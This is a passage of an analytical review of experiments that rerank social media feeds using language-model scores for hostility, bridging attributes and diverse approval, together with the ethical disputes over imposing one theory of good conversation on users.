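A one-minute test with a mock page can't show what happens when someone's own feed changes for days. In earlier field experiments, around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed people posts in chronological order, removed reshares, or reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarization. They didn't depend on what a post said, so the experiments didn't test whether selecting posts by their content would reduce polarization.

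Jia, Lam and colleagues laid the groundwork for such a test in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023). They had a language model rate posts for their effect on democratic attitudes, then used the ratings to rank a feed in an online experiment. To define the ratings, they adapted survey questions about the eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party, that Voelkel and colleagues had tried to change in their study of 25 treatments. The model agreed with trained raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and feeds ranked by its scores reduced partisan animosity in the experiment.

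Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues applied the method to real feeds in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), describes the experiment in detail. The experiment ran on X for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. A language model gave each political post one point for each of the eight attitudes it expressed, and the researchers treated posts with four or more points as hostile. At the start, these posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

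After three days without changes, the software pushed all hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure by 91%. For others, it inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds at random positions, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the experiment, participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party on the 0–100 thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs.

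The opposite movements are more convincing together, because a flaw in the method that pushed everyone in one direction could not produce both. Each estimate is still imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. It is also puzzling that demoting an average of 85 posts a day and inserting an average of 11 had effects of about the same size. Perhaps a hostile post taken from a stranger's feed is more striking than one the reader would have seen anyway, or perhaps the estimates are too rough to compare.

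Participants also answered short surveys inside the feed. Seeing fewer hostile posts lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and seeing more raised them by similar amounts. In the survey after the experiment, the differences in emotion were no longer significant. The time participants spent on X and their numbers of likes and reposts did not change detectably, and 74% noticed no effect on their experience. Jia told Northeastern University's news service that the team removed nothing, so a participant who scrolled far enough would still reach the demoted posts.

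The experiment supports lowering the rank of hostile content, at least for partisan Americans who use X on a computer during an election. It doesn't test the positive attributes, since a post without contempt for the other party may not be curious, compassionate or well reasoned.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested both approaches. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group of about 2,700 or to one of five groups of roughly 1,300 to 1,450, each with a different ranker. A panel of researchers helped choose three of the rankers through an open competition. The study covered Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, and each participant kept the same ranker throughout.

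The two Perspective rankers only reordered posts and comments, while the other three changed which posts appeared. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that cut against party stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that GPT-4o-mini predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would value. Add News inserted stories from 95 news outlets that rating services consider reliable, weighted one quarter left-leaning, half moderate and one quarter right-leaning. It matched the stories to each reader's interests and capped them at 15% of the feed.

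The team had to contact more than 250,000 people to get about 17,000 to install the extension, and 9,386 of those kept it for a week and completed the first survey. Just over half of the eligible participants answered either of the two later surveys, one before the November election and one before the January inauguration. Completion rates did not differ between groups, so dropout probably didn't cause the differences in their results. However, people who keep a research extension for months may not resemble other users.

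The main measure of polarization combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. Averaged over the five rankers, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05), enough to move a person from the median to about the 49th percentile. On the thermometer, the gap between feelings for one's own party and for the other fell by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, a drop that was significant only at the 10% level.

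Stray's 1.5 degrees and Piccardi's 2.1 measure different things, although Stray and colleagues present the two figures together as a sign that results are starting to replicate. Piccardi's is the change in warmth toward the other party, while Stray's is the change in the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other. Stray's participants felt slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own, and neither change was significant alone. If the two changes contributed equally, warmth toward the other party rose by only about three-quarters of a degree.

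Participants had little exposure to the reranked feeds, averaging about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. Although the study ran for six months, they had seen the changes for only three to four months by the January survey. The Perspective rankers started on 6 September. The others started in October, but didn't start on Facebook until the last third of that month. The different starting dates also make comparisons between the rankers less precise.

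This table gives each ranker's effects. The first two columns are in standard deviations, the others in minutes a day, and an asterisk again marks significance at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
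| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Promoting the positive attributes alone did not reduce polarization significantly, while promoting them and demoting the harmful ones did. Demotion may explain the difference, which would fit Piccardi's result and the research on outrage, but the data cannot distinguish the effects of the two rankers. The 95% interval for Uprank Bridging runs from about −0.05 to +0.02, which includes the effect of the rule that did both. The experiment therefore leaves open whether promoting positive attributes reduces polarization on its own.

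All five estimates point toward less polarization, which makes a fluke less likely. But the team registered ten main outcomes in advance, and the more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is that one appears significant by chance. If the 5% threshold were divided among the ten, the polarization result would not be significant. That correction is harsh for the outcome that four of the five rankers were designed to change, but it shows that the result is only narrowly significant.

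The effect may also depend on X. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the rankers started, the estimate shrank to −0.015 and was no longer significant. They gave no breakdown that would show whether political conflict is more common on X, whether the classifiers work better on its short posts, or whether the smaller sample had less chance of detecting an effect.

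#### Time and experience

In their headline results, Stray and colleagues report that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. They describe these figures as averages over all five rankers, but the figures seem to belong to the two Perspective rankers. The results for those two rankers alone match all three figures to within a thousandth of a minute, and the plain average of the five rankers' separate effects on X is a gain of only 0.13. Either way, the effects are small and vary by platform. Most of the new orders increased time spent on X, so X's own ranking presumably did not maximize it. The researchers say they can't explain why time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X.

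People reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations (p < 0.01), and the statistical evidence for this is stronger than for the polarization result. The questions asked whether, in the past two weeks, participants had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or that they thought was bad for the world. Two rankers, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, account for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that participants did not follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts they might have valued. Stray and colleagues add that news can be depressing and that people may dislike seeing their preconceptions contradicted. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also admits that the team had no real cycle of testing the rankers with users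 first.

Add News reduced polarization the most but also worsened reported experience the most, which a platform would notice. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization nearly as much without a significant fall in reported experience. This is the study's best argument for reordering a feed by attribute scores instead of adding content to it.

#### Trust, violence and knowledge

Stray and colleagues also report that social trust rose by 1.7 points out of 100, most clearly for Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. But the question as printed runs from 0 for "most people can be trusted" to 100 for "you can't be too careful", so a higher score means less trust. The researchers may have reversed the scale before the analysis, but they don't say so, and the finding is hard to rely on until they clarify this.

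The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy for the other party or knowledge of the news. Add News was meant to improve scores on the news quiz but didn't. Participants who weren't Democrats scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the quiz than comparable people in the control group, while Democrats' scores didn't change significantly. Some odd results will appear by chance across two dozen subgroup comparisons, but this one was significant at the 1% level, so it is worth trying to replicate before anyone deploys such a ranker.

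Whether these results matter depends partly on whether affective polarization is the right target, which researchers dispute, and partly on how the effect would change if a platform adopted a ranker for everyone. The team expects a larger effect, because the change would reach phones and because less polarized people share less polarizing material. The design could not test either claim. The effect could instead shrink if writers learned to game the scores.

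Jigsaw partly funded the two Perspective rankers, and its staff helped build them. The researchers declare no competing interests. The funding doesn't seem to have kept unfavorable results out of the paper, which reports that Uprank Bridging had no significant effect. But Saltz's study was also Jigsaw's work, so most of the evidence on ranking by Jigsaw's positive attributes comes from projects involving Jigsaw, which has a stake in those attributes.

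### Showing people the score

A site can also display a score and let people respond to it. *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025) tested this with 496 Americans. For each of four questions, on subjects such as immigration and military spending, participants chose which of four ready-made Reddit comments they would most like to post. Two of the comments had many upvotes and a low "expert score", and the other two had few upvotes and a high expert score. GPT-4o assigned the expert scores, from 0 to 10, using ideas from positive psychology, the study of well-being and character strengths.

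With no scores shown, 67.2% of choices went to comments that GPT-4o had rated highly. Showing only the popularity score cut this share to 50.9%, and showing only the expert score raised it to 83.5%. With both shown, the share was 68.5%, about the same as with neither, so the expert score offset the effect of the popularity score but did not raise the share further.

Wu and Zhao emphasize the gain over showing popularity alone, which is the norm on social media. They report this gain as 32.6 percentage points, but that is the gap between the expert-only and popularity-only screens. The correct figure is 17.6 points. This is somewhat encouraging for a platform that already shows likes, though it could apparently get the same benefit by hiding them.

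The study shows little about whether the score is any good. Participants were told that experts had rated the comments but not who the experts were, so they may have been deferring to the label. The study also measured success by GPT-4o's own score, so if GPT-4o overrates polite but empty comments, a display that steers people toward them counts as an improvement.

### Rankings on working platforms

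For years, platforms have ranked content partly by predicted judgements of its quality, but they rarely explain how. Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, about what the companies have revealed or leaked. Facebook asked samples of users whether a post was good for the world, then trained a model to predict how each user would answer for a given post. YouTube predicts whether people would call a video sensationalist or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

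Like the classifiers for constructiveness, Facebook's model learns to imitate human answers. Jigsaw's raters applied a written definition to strangers' comments, whereas Facebook's users gave their opinions of posts from their own feeds. Facebook could ask its question without a theory of good conversation. But a partisan may think an insulting post about the other party is very good for the world, and a model that predicts that answer well will promote the post to that person.

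Quality signals can also benefit the business. In 2019 Facebook removed every quality signal from some users' feeds, and Stray told Hendrix that those users eventually used Facebook less. Iyer added that the benefit of keeping the signals took about two years to appear, which helps explain why managers accountable for quarterly results resist them. He also said that engagement still dominates Facebook's ranking.

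In 2019, Fujita, Kobayashi and Okumura built a dataset for ranking news comments by constructiveness, as part of research connected with Yahoo Japan's news service. Kobayashi and colleagues also described an in-house competition to rank constructive comments in a news service. *HotComment* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how popular a comment will be, cites both projects, although popularity and constructiveness are separate targets.

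The accounts from the large platforms are more than two years old, and companies treat ranking as a trade secret and can change it without notice. The most concrete public plan is GreenEarth, open-source software that members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building to let people on Bluesky, a social network with user-made feeds, choose or create prosocial feeds. Researchers could also use it to run experiments on people who had picked such a feed, though those people would probably differ from Stray's participants, who did not choose theirs.

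### The experiments as evidence about the classifiers

Each field experiment tested a classifier in combination with a ranking rule, a platform and its users. None was designed to test whether the classifier measures the quality it is named for, and neither a success nor a failure of the combination would show whether it does.

Uprank Bridging's null result is hard to interpret. The compassion and curiosity scores may miss real compassion and curiosity, strangers' compassionate posts may not change feelings about a party, or eight minutes a day may be too little. The classifiers for the six attributes in the rule had done well against human labels, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.96, but so had the nuance classifier, which was discarded. Diverse Approval's null result is even harder to interpret because nobody had systematically validated its GPT-4o-mini scores, so it isn't evidence against the idea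 that posts with support on both sides reduce polarization.

Even a positive result doesn't establish that the scores separate fair political argument from hostile argument. Posts that score high for outrage, fear and stereotyping are often political, so a ranker that demotes them may show people less politics of every kind, and that alone could soften feelings about the parties. Piccardi's experiment has the same weakness, because demoting a third of the political posts also reduces the amount of politics in the feed, and inserting hostile ones increases it. A control group that had the same number of political posts moved at random would distinguish the effect of hostility from the effect of seeing more or less politics. Stray and colleagues have deferred their figures on how many political posts people saw to a later paper.

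Add News reduced polarization as much as any ranker, though it did not score posts for any conversational quality. It chose outlets by their published reliability ratings and stories by their similarity to what each user had read. A fall in polarization is therefore not by itself evidence that a system has found the curious or compassionate posts.

Saltz's study comes closest to testing the classifiers, because readers judged the comments that the scores had selected. But the researchers asked whether the comments were informative or trustworthy, not whether they were curious or constructive by the codebook's definitions. Researchers could easily add this test to any of these experiments by hiding the scores and asking people from both parties to judge the posts that a ranker moved to the top and those it moved down for the attribute being scored. They could also include a ranker that sorts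 by length, to show whether any other classifier mostly tracks length, as the nuance classifier does.

The Challenge team recorded 196 million posts and comments that appeared in participants' feeds but has not yet analysed the text. It plans to release the data in anonymous form. Raters could then check what participants saw when the software promoted compassion, and whether those who saw more compassion were the ones whose feelings changed.

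## Disputes over building one theory of good conversation into ranking

Longer experiments could show whether ranking by these scores makes partisans dislike each other less, but not whether a platform ought to rank that way. Some critics object that the definitions penalise justified anger, or that calmer politics isn't always fairer. Others doubt that a company should settle such questions for its users.

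### Justified anger

Suppose the tenants of a block of flats post this, and every factual claim in it is true: "Our landlord has known about the black mould since October. The building has failed two council inspections, three children here now need inhalers, and he has just raised the rent. It's disgusting. He should be ashamed."

Wheelock, Friedman and colleagues, in *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset*, the notes published with Jigsaw's labelled comments, define moral outrage as anger, disgust or frustration toward people or entities "who seem to violate the author's ethical values or standards". The tenants' post fits every part of this definition, which applies even if the accusation is false or the anger disproportionate. A more accurate classifier would therefore be more likely to give the post a high score.

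The post would probably do badly on other attributes too. Under the same notes, a statement counts as alienation if it sets up "an us vs. them context", which describes almost any group's complaint about someone with power over it. The definition in Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' paper on the same dataset lacks that phrase, so the tenants' post might not be labeled alienation under that definition. The reasoning attribute requires specific points made without disrespect, so "He should be ashamed" could keep the post from getting credit for mentioning the inspections.

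The table applies the fuller ranking rule from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to this post and to a neighbour's polite question, "Has anyone had luck getting damp treated? Grateful for any tips." The attribute scores are invented.

| Score | Tenants' post | Polite question |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six positive attributes | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Fearmongering and stereotyping, each | 0.20 | 0.02 |
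| Outrage, scapegoating and alienation, merged | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Average of the four toxicity attributes | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Ranking score | −0.03 | 0.38 |

The outrage score explains little of this gap. Its weight is 1/18, so a score of 0.9 lowers the post's total by only 0.05. The post falls mainly because anger also affects so many of the other scores.

The objection's premises are that anger can be an accurate response to mistreatment, and that people with a real grievance have more reason to be angry than the people they are complaining about. If both are true, a ranker that demotes anger reduces the reach of aggrieved people more than that of their opponents, even though it applies the same rule to everyone.

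In *A review and provocation*, Kreiss and McGregor (2023) defend Black activists who reject "respectability politics", the expectation that a disadvantaged group must behave in ways the dominant group approves of before anyone will listen. They also argue that not all incivility is equal, citing research by Patrícia Rossini that finds intolerance most worrying when it threatens minorities and activists. This argument resembles Papacharissi's distinction between bad manners and denying people their rights.

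Defenders can reply that the attributes describe manner, not opinion. The same ranker would demote a landlord who ranted about ungrateful tenants, and the tenants could state their own facts calmly. They might persuade more people that way, since Kubin and colleagues found that stories about harm earn respect from opponents. This reply shows that the definition doesn't favour landlords' opinions, but it doesn't answer the second premise, because staying calm is still easier for the landlord, who doesn't have to live with the mould.

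Researchers don't yet know how often a ranker would bury accurate complaints. They could find out by scoring complaints that inspectors or journalists had verified and seeing where they land in real feeds. Raters may make the problem worse if they overestimate outrage, as Brady's observers did. A narrower target would avoid much of the problem. Piccardi and colleagues demoted only posts that expressed several attitudes such as partisan animosity and support for political violence, and the tenants' post expresses none of these. The objection therefore applies more to the outrage attribute, and to positive attributes that require politeness, than to content-based ranking in general.

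### Warmer relations and less pressure for change

If the ranking works and tenants come to see their landlord as a decent man with problems of his own, they might stop organising and trust him to make the repairs.

In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) found evidence for both halves of this worry. Their first study placed participants in high-power or low-power groups, which then met to discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. Low-power members who had discussed common ground expected fairer treatment from the other group than those who had discussed differences, but the high-power groups' behaviour did not justify that optimism. In the second study, a survey of Israeli Arabs, those who reported more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer tended to support social change less. According to the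 Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, also titled *The Irony of Harmony*, positive contact can also make members of disadvantaged groups less aware of inequalities in power and resources.

The first study shows that the topic of conversation can raise people's expectations. The second found only a correlation between higher expectations and weaker support for change. People who already thought Jews were fair may have sought more contact or remembered it more kindly. The experiment also compared two kinds of contact, so it doesn't show that talking about common ground is worse than not talking at all.

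Of Jigsaw's attributes, affinity is closest to the common-ground condition because it rewards references to shared interests or outlooks. A curious question or a well-reasoned comment could just as easily be about what divides two groups. If the finding carries over to feeds, it counts more against affinity than against the other attributes.

Warmer feelings among the advantaged might not make up for the lost pressure for change, since a landlord may come to like his tenants and still vote against rent control. *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality*, which reports a survey of 1,917 Black and white South Africans, starts from earlier research showing that people who accept racial equality in principle often oppose the policies meant to achieve it.

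Proponents reply that they want to make conflict less destructive, not to end it. Jonathan Stray, who leads the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, explained this aim in an interview, *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* (Hendrix, 2021). Stray follows a peacebuilding tradition called conflict transformation, which shares this aim and treats conflict as a normal part of how societies change. Its goal is a "just peace", because its followers expect fighting to resume if nobody addresses the injustice behind it. Stray and colleagues also appeal to agonistic democratic theory, which holds that democracy needs lasting conflict between opponents who accept each other's right to take part.

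This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the researchers want everybody to agree. But their experiment measured better conflict by affective polarization, empathy for the other side and support for political violence. A ranker that helped people argue more fairly could produce the same results on all three as one that made disadvantaged people give up. A future experiment could also ask participants whether they would sign a petition, join a tenants' association or support a particular reform. If feelings warmed and these answers held steady, Saguy's finding would be less of a worry for feeds.

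### Polarization between unequal groups

Kreiss and McGregor go further and question whether polarization is the right problem to solve. They observe that party loyalties in the United States line up closely with race, religion and other social divisions, and that the groups on either side have unequal power. When a weaker group demands equality, members of the dominant group often resist, and the two sides move further apart. Rising polarization may therefore be a by-product of a society becoming more democratic. They also point out that during the period of low polarization that many researchers use for comparison, white authoritarian governments ruled the American South with the general support of both parties.

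Kreiss and McGregor's main example is Black Lives Matter. They cite a study by Jardina and Ollerenshaw, which found that white Democrats and white Republicans perhaps disagree about race more than ever, largely because white Democrats have become more favourable to Black Americans. White Democrats now support government assistance to Black Americans as strongly as Black Americans do. Kreiss and McGregor consider that kind of polarization good for democracy.

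They also object to the feeling thermometer, which measures how cold people feel toward a party but not whether they have good reason to. A voter who dislikes a party for trying to overturn an election could give the same rating as a voter who dislikes it for the race of its supporters. By this measure, a ranker designed to reduce coldness would succeed if it made either voter feel warmer toward the party.

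The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Kreiss and McGregor accept that polarization becomes a problem when it is so extreme that people stop treating their opponents as legitimate or expecting them to hold fair elections. Stray told Hendrix that the argument about racial inequality was "basically true", but that a working democracy needs peace as well as justice. He added that a bit less than half the country has a different set of concerns, and that nobody will get far without being able to discuss them. Kreiss and McGregor would probably reply that he skips the question of whether those concerns are compatible with equal rights, which he deliberately left open.

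Historical evidence shows that movements for equality have coincided with polarization and often provoked it, but not that those movements would have failed if people had seen fewer hostile posts. Kreiss and McGregor argue that demoting emotional content could hurt movements that rely on moral language. This is plausible, since many people shared angry and painful stories under the Black Lives Matter hashtag, but there is no way to test how that movement would have fared with a different feed.

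The example of white Americans' racial attitudes also concerns a gap in opinions, while the field experiments targeted dislike. In principle, a ranker could reduce dislike without changing disagreement about policy. Testing this would require asking people about the disputed policies as well as measuring dislike with a feeling thermometer.

Relying on a single measure is risky. *Bridging Systems*, by Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites an experiment in which one treatment reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence. Whether that is an improvement is a value judgement, and a company that optimises only to reduce animosity makes it without noticing.

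### Disputed findings in a running system

Psychologists regularly revise one another's findings, but a ranker built on a finding keeps applying it to every user of the platform until someone changes the software.

The idea of the filter bubble shows how building a theory into ranking could go wrong. Stray told Hendrix that merely increasing people's exposure to opponents can make relations worse. Many people had believed that algorithms polarize users by showing them only their own side, which suggests showing them more of the other side, but Stray said this idea, though plausible, seemed to be false. Ovadya and Thorburn imagine a well-intentioned platform that rewards this kind of diversity. Its metrics would improve as users saw more opposing posts, and its managers might mistake this for growing understanding while relations deteriorated.

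Findings can also differ between countries. Stray described an experiment where Americans who stayed off Facebook for a month before an election became slightly less polarized. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off it during Genocide Remembrance Week became more polarized than those who didn't, apparently because they knew few people from other groups offline. A company that had only the American result might have expected the same in Bosnia. Parts of the theory behind the bridging attributes are also weak, and most of the research on it comes from the United States.

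A ranker also affects how people write. Stray mentioned an experiment in which putting a civil comment at the top of a thread improved the discussion that followed, as judged by readers and by how often moderators had to step in. In another, a three-line notice about which comments were appropriate nearly halved the number that moderators removed from a Reddit science forum. He offered these as signs that small changes can help, but they also suggest that whoever decides what comes first has some control over what others write.

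Stray and colleagues hope that journalists and politicians will become more constructive if platforms reward them for it. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, worries about the same effect. Clyde asks whether climate campaigners should soften deeply troubling news to suit such a system, and argues that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward". A campaigner who learned that measured posts reach more people might write one even when the facts were alarming.

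Proponents reply that ranking by engagement also influences how people write, and Stray and colleagues cite research in which creators changed their behaviour in response to algorithms. They also say that anyone who deploys a prosocial ranker should watch for unintended harm. They reported the unwelcome results of their study, but a company running a ranker has no obligation to do the same.

The experiments gave writers no reason to change, so they did not test the most important effect, which is what would happen if a million people learned to write for the classifier. The measured effects on readers are small, which limits both the harm and the benefit. Until somebody tests the effect on writers, a platform could at least set a date by which it must re-examine the ranker's assumptions or switch it off.

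### The company's wording and the users' consent

The argument about consent starts from the lack of agreed definitions for "respect" and "alienation". Jigsaw had to choose some wording, and that wording then spreads. The labels and definitions are in the public domain, so anyone can train a model on them without asking. Jigsaw froze the online repository in August 2025, but this did not withdraw them. Yet even this one dataset has two published definitions of alienation that don't match.

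The term "toxicity" has a similar history. Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) responds to a critic who objects to the word because it has no agreed definition and because people sometimes use it "to avoid hard debates about democratic governance". Jigsaw's toxicity classifier nevertheless became a standard tool for moderators and researchers, and neither the people whose comments it scored nor their readers had a say in the definition.

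One name for this complaint is paternalism. The best-developed version concerns Click-Gap, a change that Facebook made in 2019. It lowered the rank of links that got many clicks from within Facebook but few from the rest of the web, a pattern typical of fake news. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham called this paternalistic. By their definition, a company acts paternalistically if it meets two conditions:

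1. It acts regardless of what it believes its users want.
2. It acts just because it judges that doing so will or might be good for them.

They thought Click-Gap met both conditions but was justified because everyone it affected could reasonably endorse it. A company that reordered every feed by compassion and curiosity purely for its users' own good would also meet both conditions.

Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, rejects the idea that paternalism depends on motive. If it did, a company could, absurdly, avoid the charge by ceasing to care about its users and making the same change for profit. Donohue argues that the trouble with paternalism is that one person makes a decision that belongs to another. A mother may insist that her young son wear a coat in freezing weather, but if she also dictates its colour, she is deciding something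 that should be up to him.

Donohue tentatively concludes that the order of Facebook's feed belongs partly to the company, partly to its users and partly to society. The feed influences what many people believe, some of its benefits are hard to get elsewhere, and users helped to build it. Users therefore cannot fairly object just because Facebook tries to make them better informed, but they can object to having no say in how it ranks posts. They can also make this objection to ranking by engagement, which Facebook chose without them too.

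This account fits prosocial ranking better than paternalism does, because such ranking is meant mostly to benefit society. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, participants reported slightly worse experiences on average, while their polarization fell slightly. If this happened across a whole platform, users would give up a little for a public benefit, as taxpayers do, and people usually expect a vote on taxes.

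Participants agreed to take part and were paid. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* names twelve academics as judges of its entries. One of their criteria was "desirability", meaning that the proposed change seemed like a good idea. Such a panel is a reasonable way to choose an experiment, but it would be a weak mandate for changing what a whole country sees. The organisers had no plans to let participants customise the ranking. They liked the idea of more user control but expected most people not to use it, so the default ranking matters.

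The best reply is that a platform can't avoid choosing what to favor. A platform that ranks by engagement assumes that people should see whatever will make them click or comment, and even a chronological feed rewards those who post most often. In a paper for the Belfer Center, Ovadya calls chronological feeds a cop-out and notes that messaging services in Kenya, India and Brazil, which don't rank by engagement, share many of social media's problems.

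This reply establishes that no option is neutral, but not that any particular theory of good conversation should be the default. Users also influence engagement ranking with every click, which they cannot do with a fixed definition. But clicks are a poor sign of approval. Stray and colleagues cite research finding that Twitter users felt angry or sad when viewing the political tweets the site recommended to them.

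Donohue doesn't think users have a strict right to opt out. They aren't entitled to any particular order, and opting out could defeat a measure against misinformation. Elected officials or regulators might be better placed to decide, though a government could abuse the power to define respectful speech. Letting readers choose their own definitions, which the next section considers, would avoid that danger. Further experiments won't settle who should decide, but surveys could show how many people on each side of politics would accept a given ranking once they understood it.

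### Ranking by approval across groups

A platform could avoid defining good content by ranking posts on approval from people who usually disagree, which Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval.

A platform first needs a record of people's reactions. Polis, the public consultation tool, keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. The software compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. It then divides them into two to five groups, choosing the number that best fits the votes. Community Notes on X places raters along a continuum instead of in groups. Neither method reads the text, so both can work in any language.

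But the result depends on how the platform groups people. Suppose 1,000 tenants and 100 landlords vote on the tenants' post, and 910 of the 1,100 approve. Suppose also that half the voters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and that a simple rule scores each post by its lowest approval rate in any group.

| Groups | Approval in each group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants and landlords | 90% and 10% | 10% |
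| Democrats and Republicans | 85% and 80% | 80% |

The same 910 votes could put the post near the bottom of the feed or near the top, depending on how voters are grouped. If the groups are tenants and landlords, the 100 landlords can nearly veto the post, and it sinks much as it did under the outrage score. Even when software finds the groups from voting patterns, somebody still decides which votes to include and how many groups to allow. Ovadya and Thorburn say it is an open problem how to tell deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing.

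Ranking that rewards common ground can overlook small minorities. If 30 of the 1,100 voters belong to a religious minority, they will probably be spread among the larger groups, and a post mocking them could win approval from both Democrats and Republicans. Ovadya and Thorburn warn that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged group, and that such a system could promote it. A classifier for alienation might catch such a post. Writing for a general audience later in 2023, Thorburn and Ovadya also say that mainstream views might be amplified at the expense of minority ones. They concede that algorithms can only partly address conflicts that come from causes such as inequality.

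Ranking by diverse approval may also fill feeds with harmless content, such as cat videos, that almost everyone likes but that does nothing for political discussion. People could use fake accounts to simulate support from the other side. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that evidence for diverse approval is limited and recommend combining several signals. These may include scores for the text itself, which would again require the platform to define good conversation.

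Clyde wrote his critique in response to an earlier version of this proposal. He contrasts the proposal with citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group spends days discussing an issue with a moderator and experts. He values these assemblies because participants leave with a considered opinion they can endorse. A feed that promotes posts acceptable to everyone skips that process, and he fears it would gradually treat dissent as a fault.

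Ovadya and Thorburn reply that approval doesn't require agreement, since someone can value an opponent's post without accepting its conclusion. Whether people vote this way may depend on what the site asks them. Stray told Hendrix about a study in which replacing the "like" button with a "respect" button led more people to click it on arguments they disagreed with but considered sound. A platform could test a ranking built on "respect" votes against one built on likes. The Diverse Approval ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge can't replace that test, because it used a language model's predictions instead of people's votes.

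## Definitions fitted to the individual reader

A platform whose scores can differ from reader to reader doesn't have to impose one definition of respect or curiosity on everyone. One argument for personal scores is that an average label can hide disagreement. If half the raters are sure that the reply "And how is that working out for you?" shows curiosity and half are sure it's a jibe, the average label of 0.5 matches no one's view, and a feed that relies on it will rank the reply in the middle, which suits neither group.

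Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between raters can carry information, so researchers should model it instead of averaging it away. The argument works only if raters differ for lasting reasons. If they were tired or reading too fast and would answer differently next week, averaging is the right way to remove the noise. Perspectivists therefore have to show that they can predict a rater's answers from that person's beliefs, experiences or earlier answers.

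### Evidence that the differences last

The largest survey is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, whose participants disagreed with about half of Perspective's most confident toxicity scores. Its 17,280 American participants each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and all five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. The survey oversampled the kinds of comment that had divided people in a pilot, so disagreement on an ordinary site would be lower.

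Some of the disagreement was related to participants' identities, experiences and beliefs. With other traits held equal, LGBTQ+ participants had 64% higher odds of rating a comment toxic than others. People who had been targets of abuse had 48% higher odds than those who hadn't, while people who had seen others abused had 22% lower odds, perhaps because they had become used to it. People who called religion very important had 84% higher odds than those who called it unimportant.

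Readers' beliefs can predict their ratings better than their identity does. In the larger of the two samples in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 people rated 15 posts, five of which were prejudiced against Black people. The more participants endorsed racist beliefs on a standard questionnaire, the less offensive they found those five posts (a correlation of −0.51). Valuing the freedom to say offensive things (−0.39) and being conservative (−0.37) showed similar but weaker correlations. Black participants rated the posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did. The links to belief were weaker in the second sample, where 173 people rated 571 posts.

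The same paper includes a small test of whose judgements Perspective's scores match. On prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). If it is real, a single score for everyone already matches some readers' judgements better than others'.

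Some disagreement among raters may be noise, and some studies have tried to remove it. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on a toxicity dataset in which, after correcting for careless labels, more than a third of raters on average still disagreed when a comment was classed as toxic. One classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 against the majority label to 0.73 when the researchers also counted the minority's labels.

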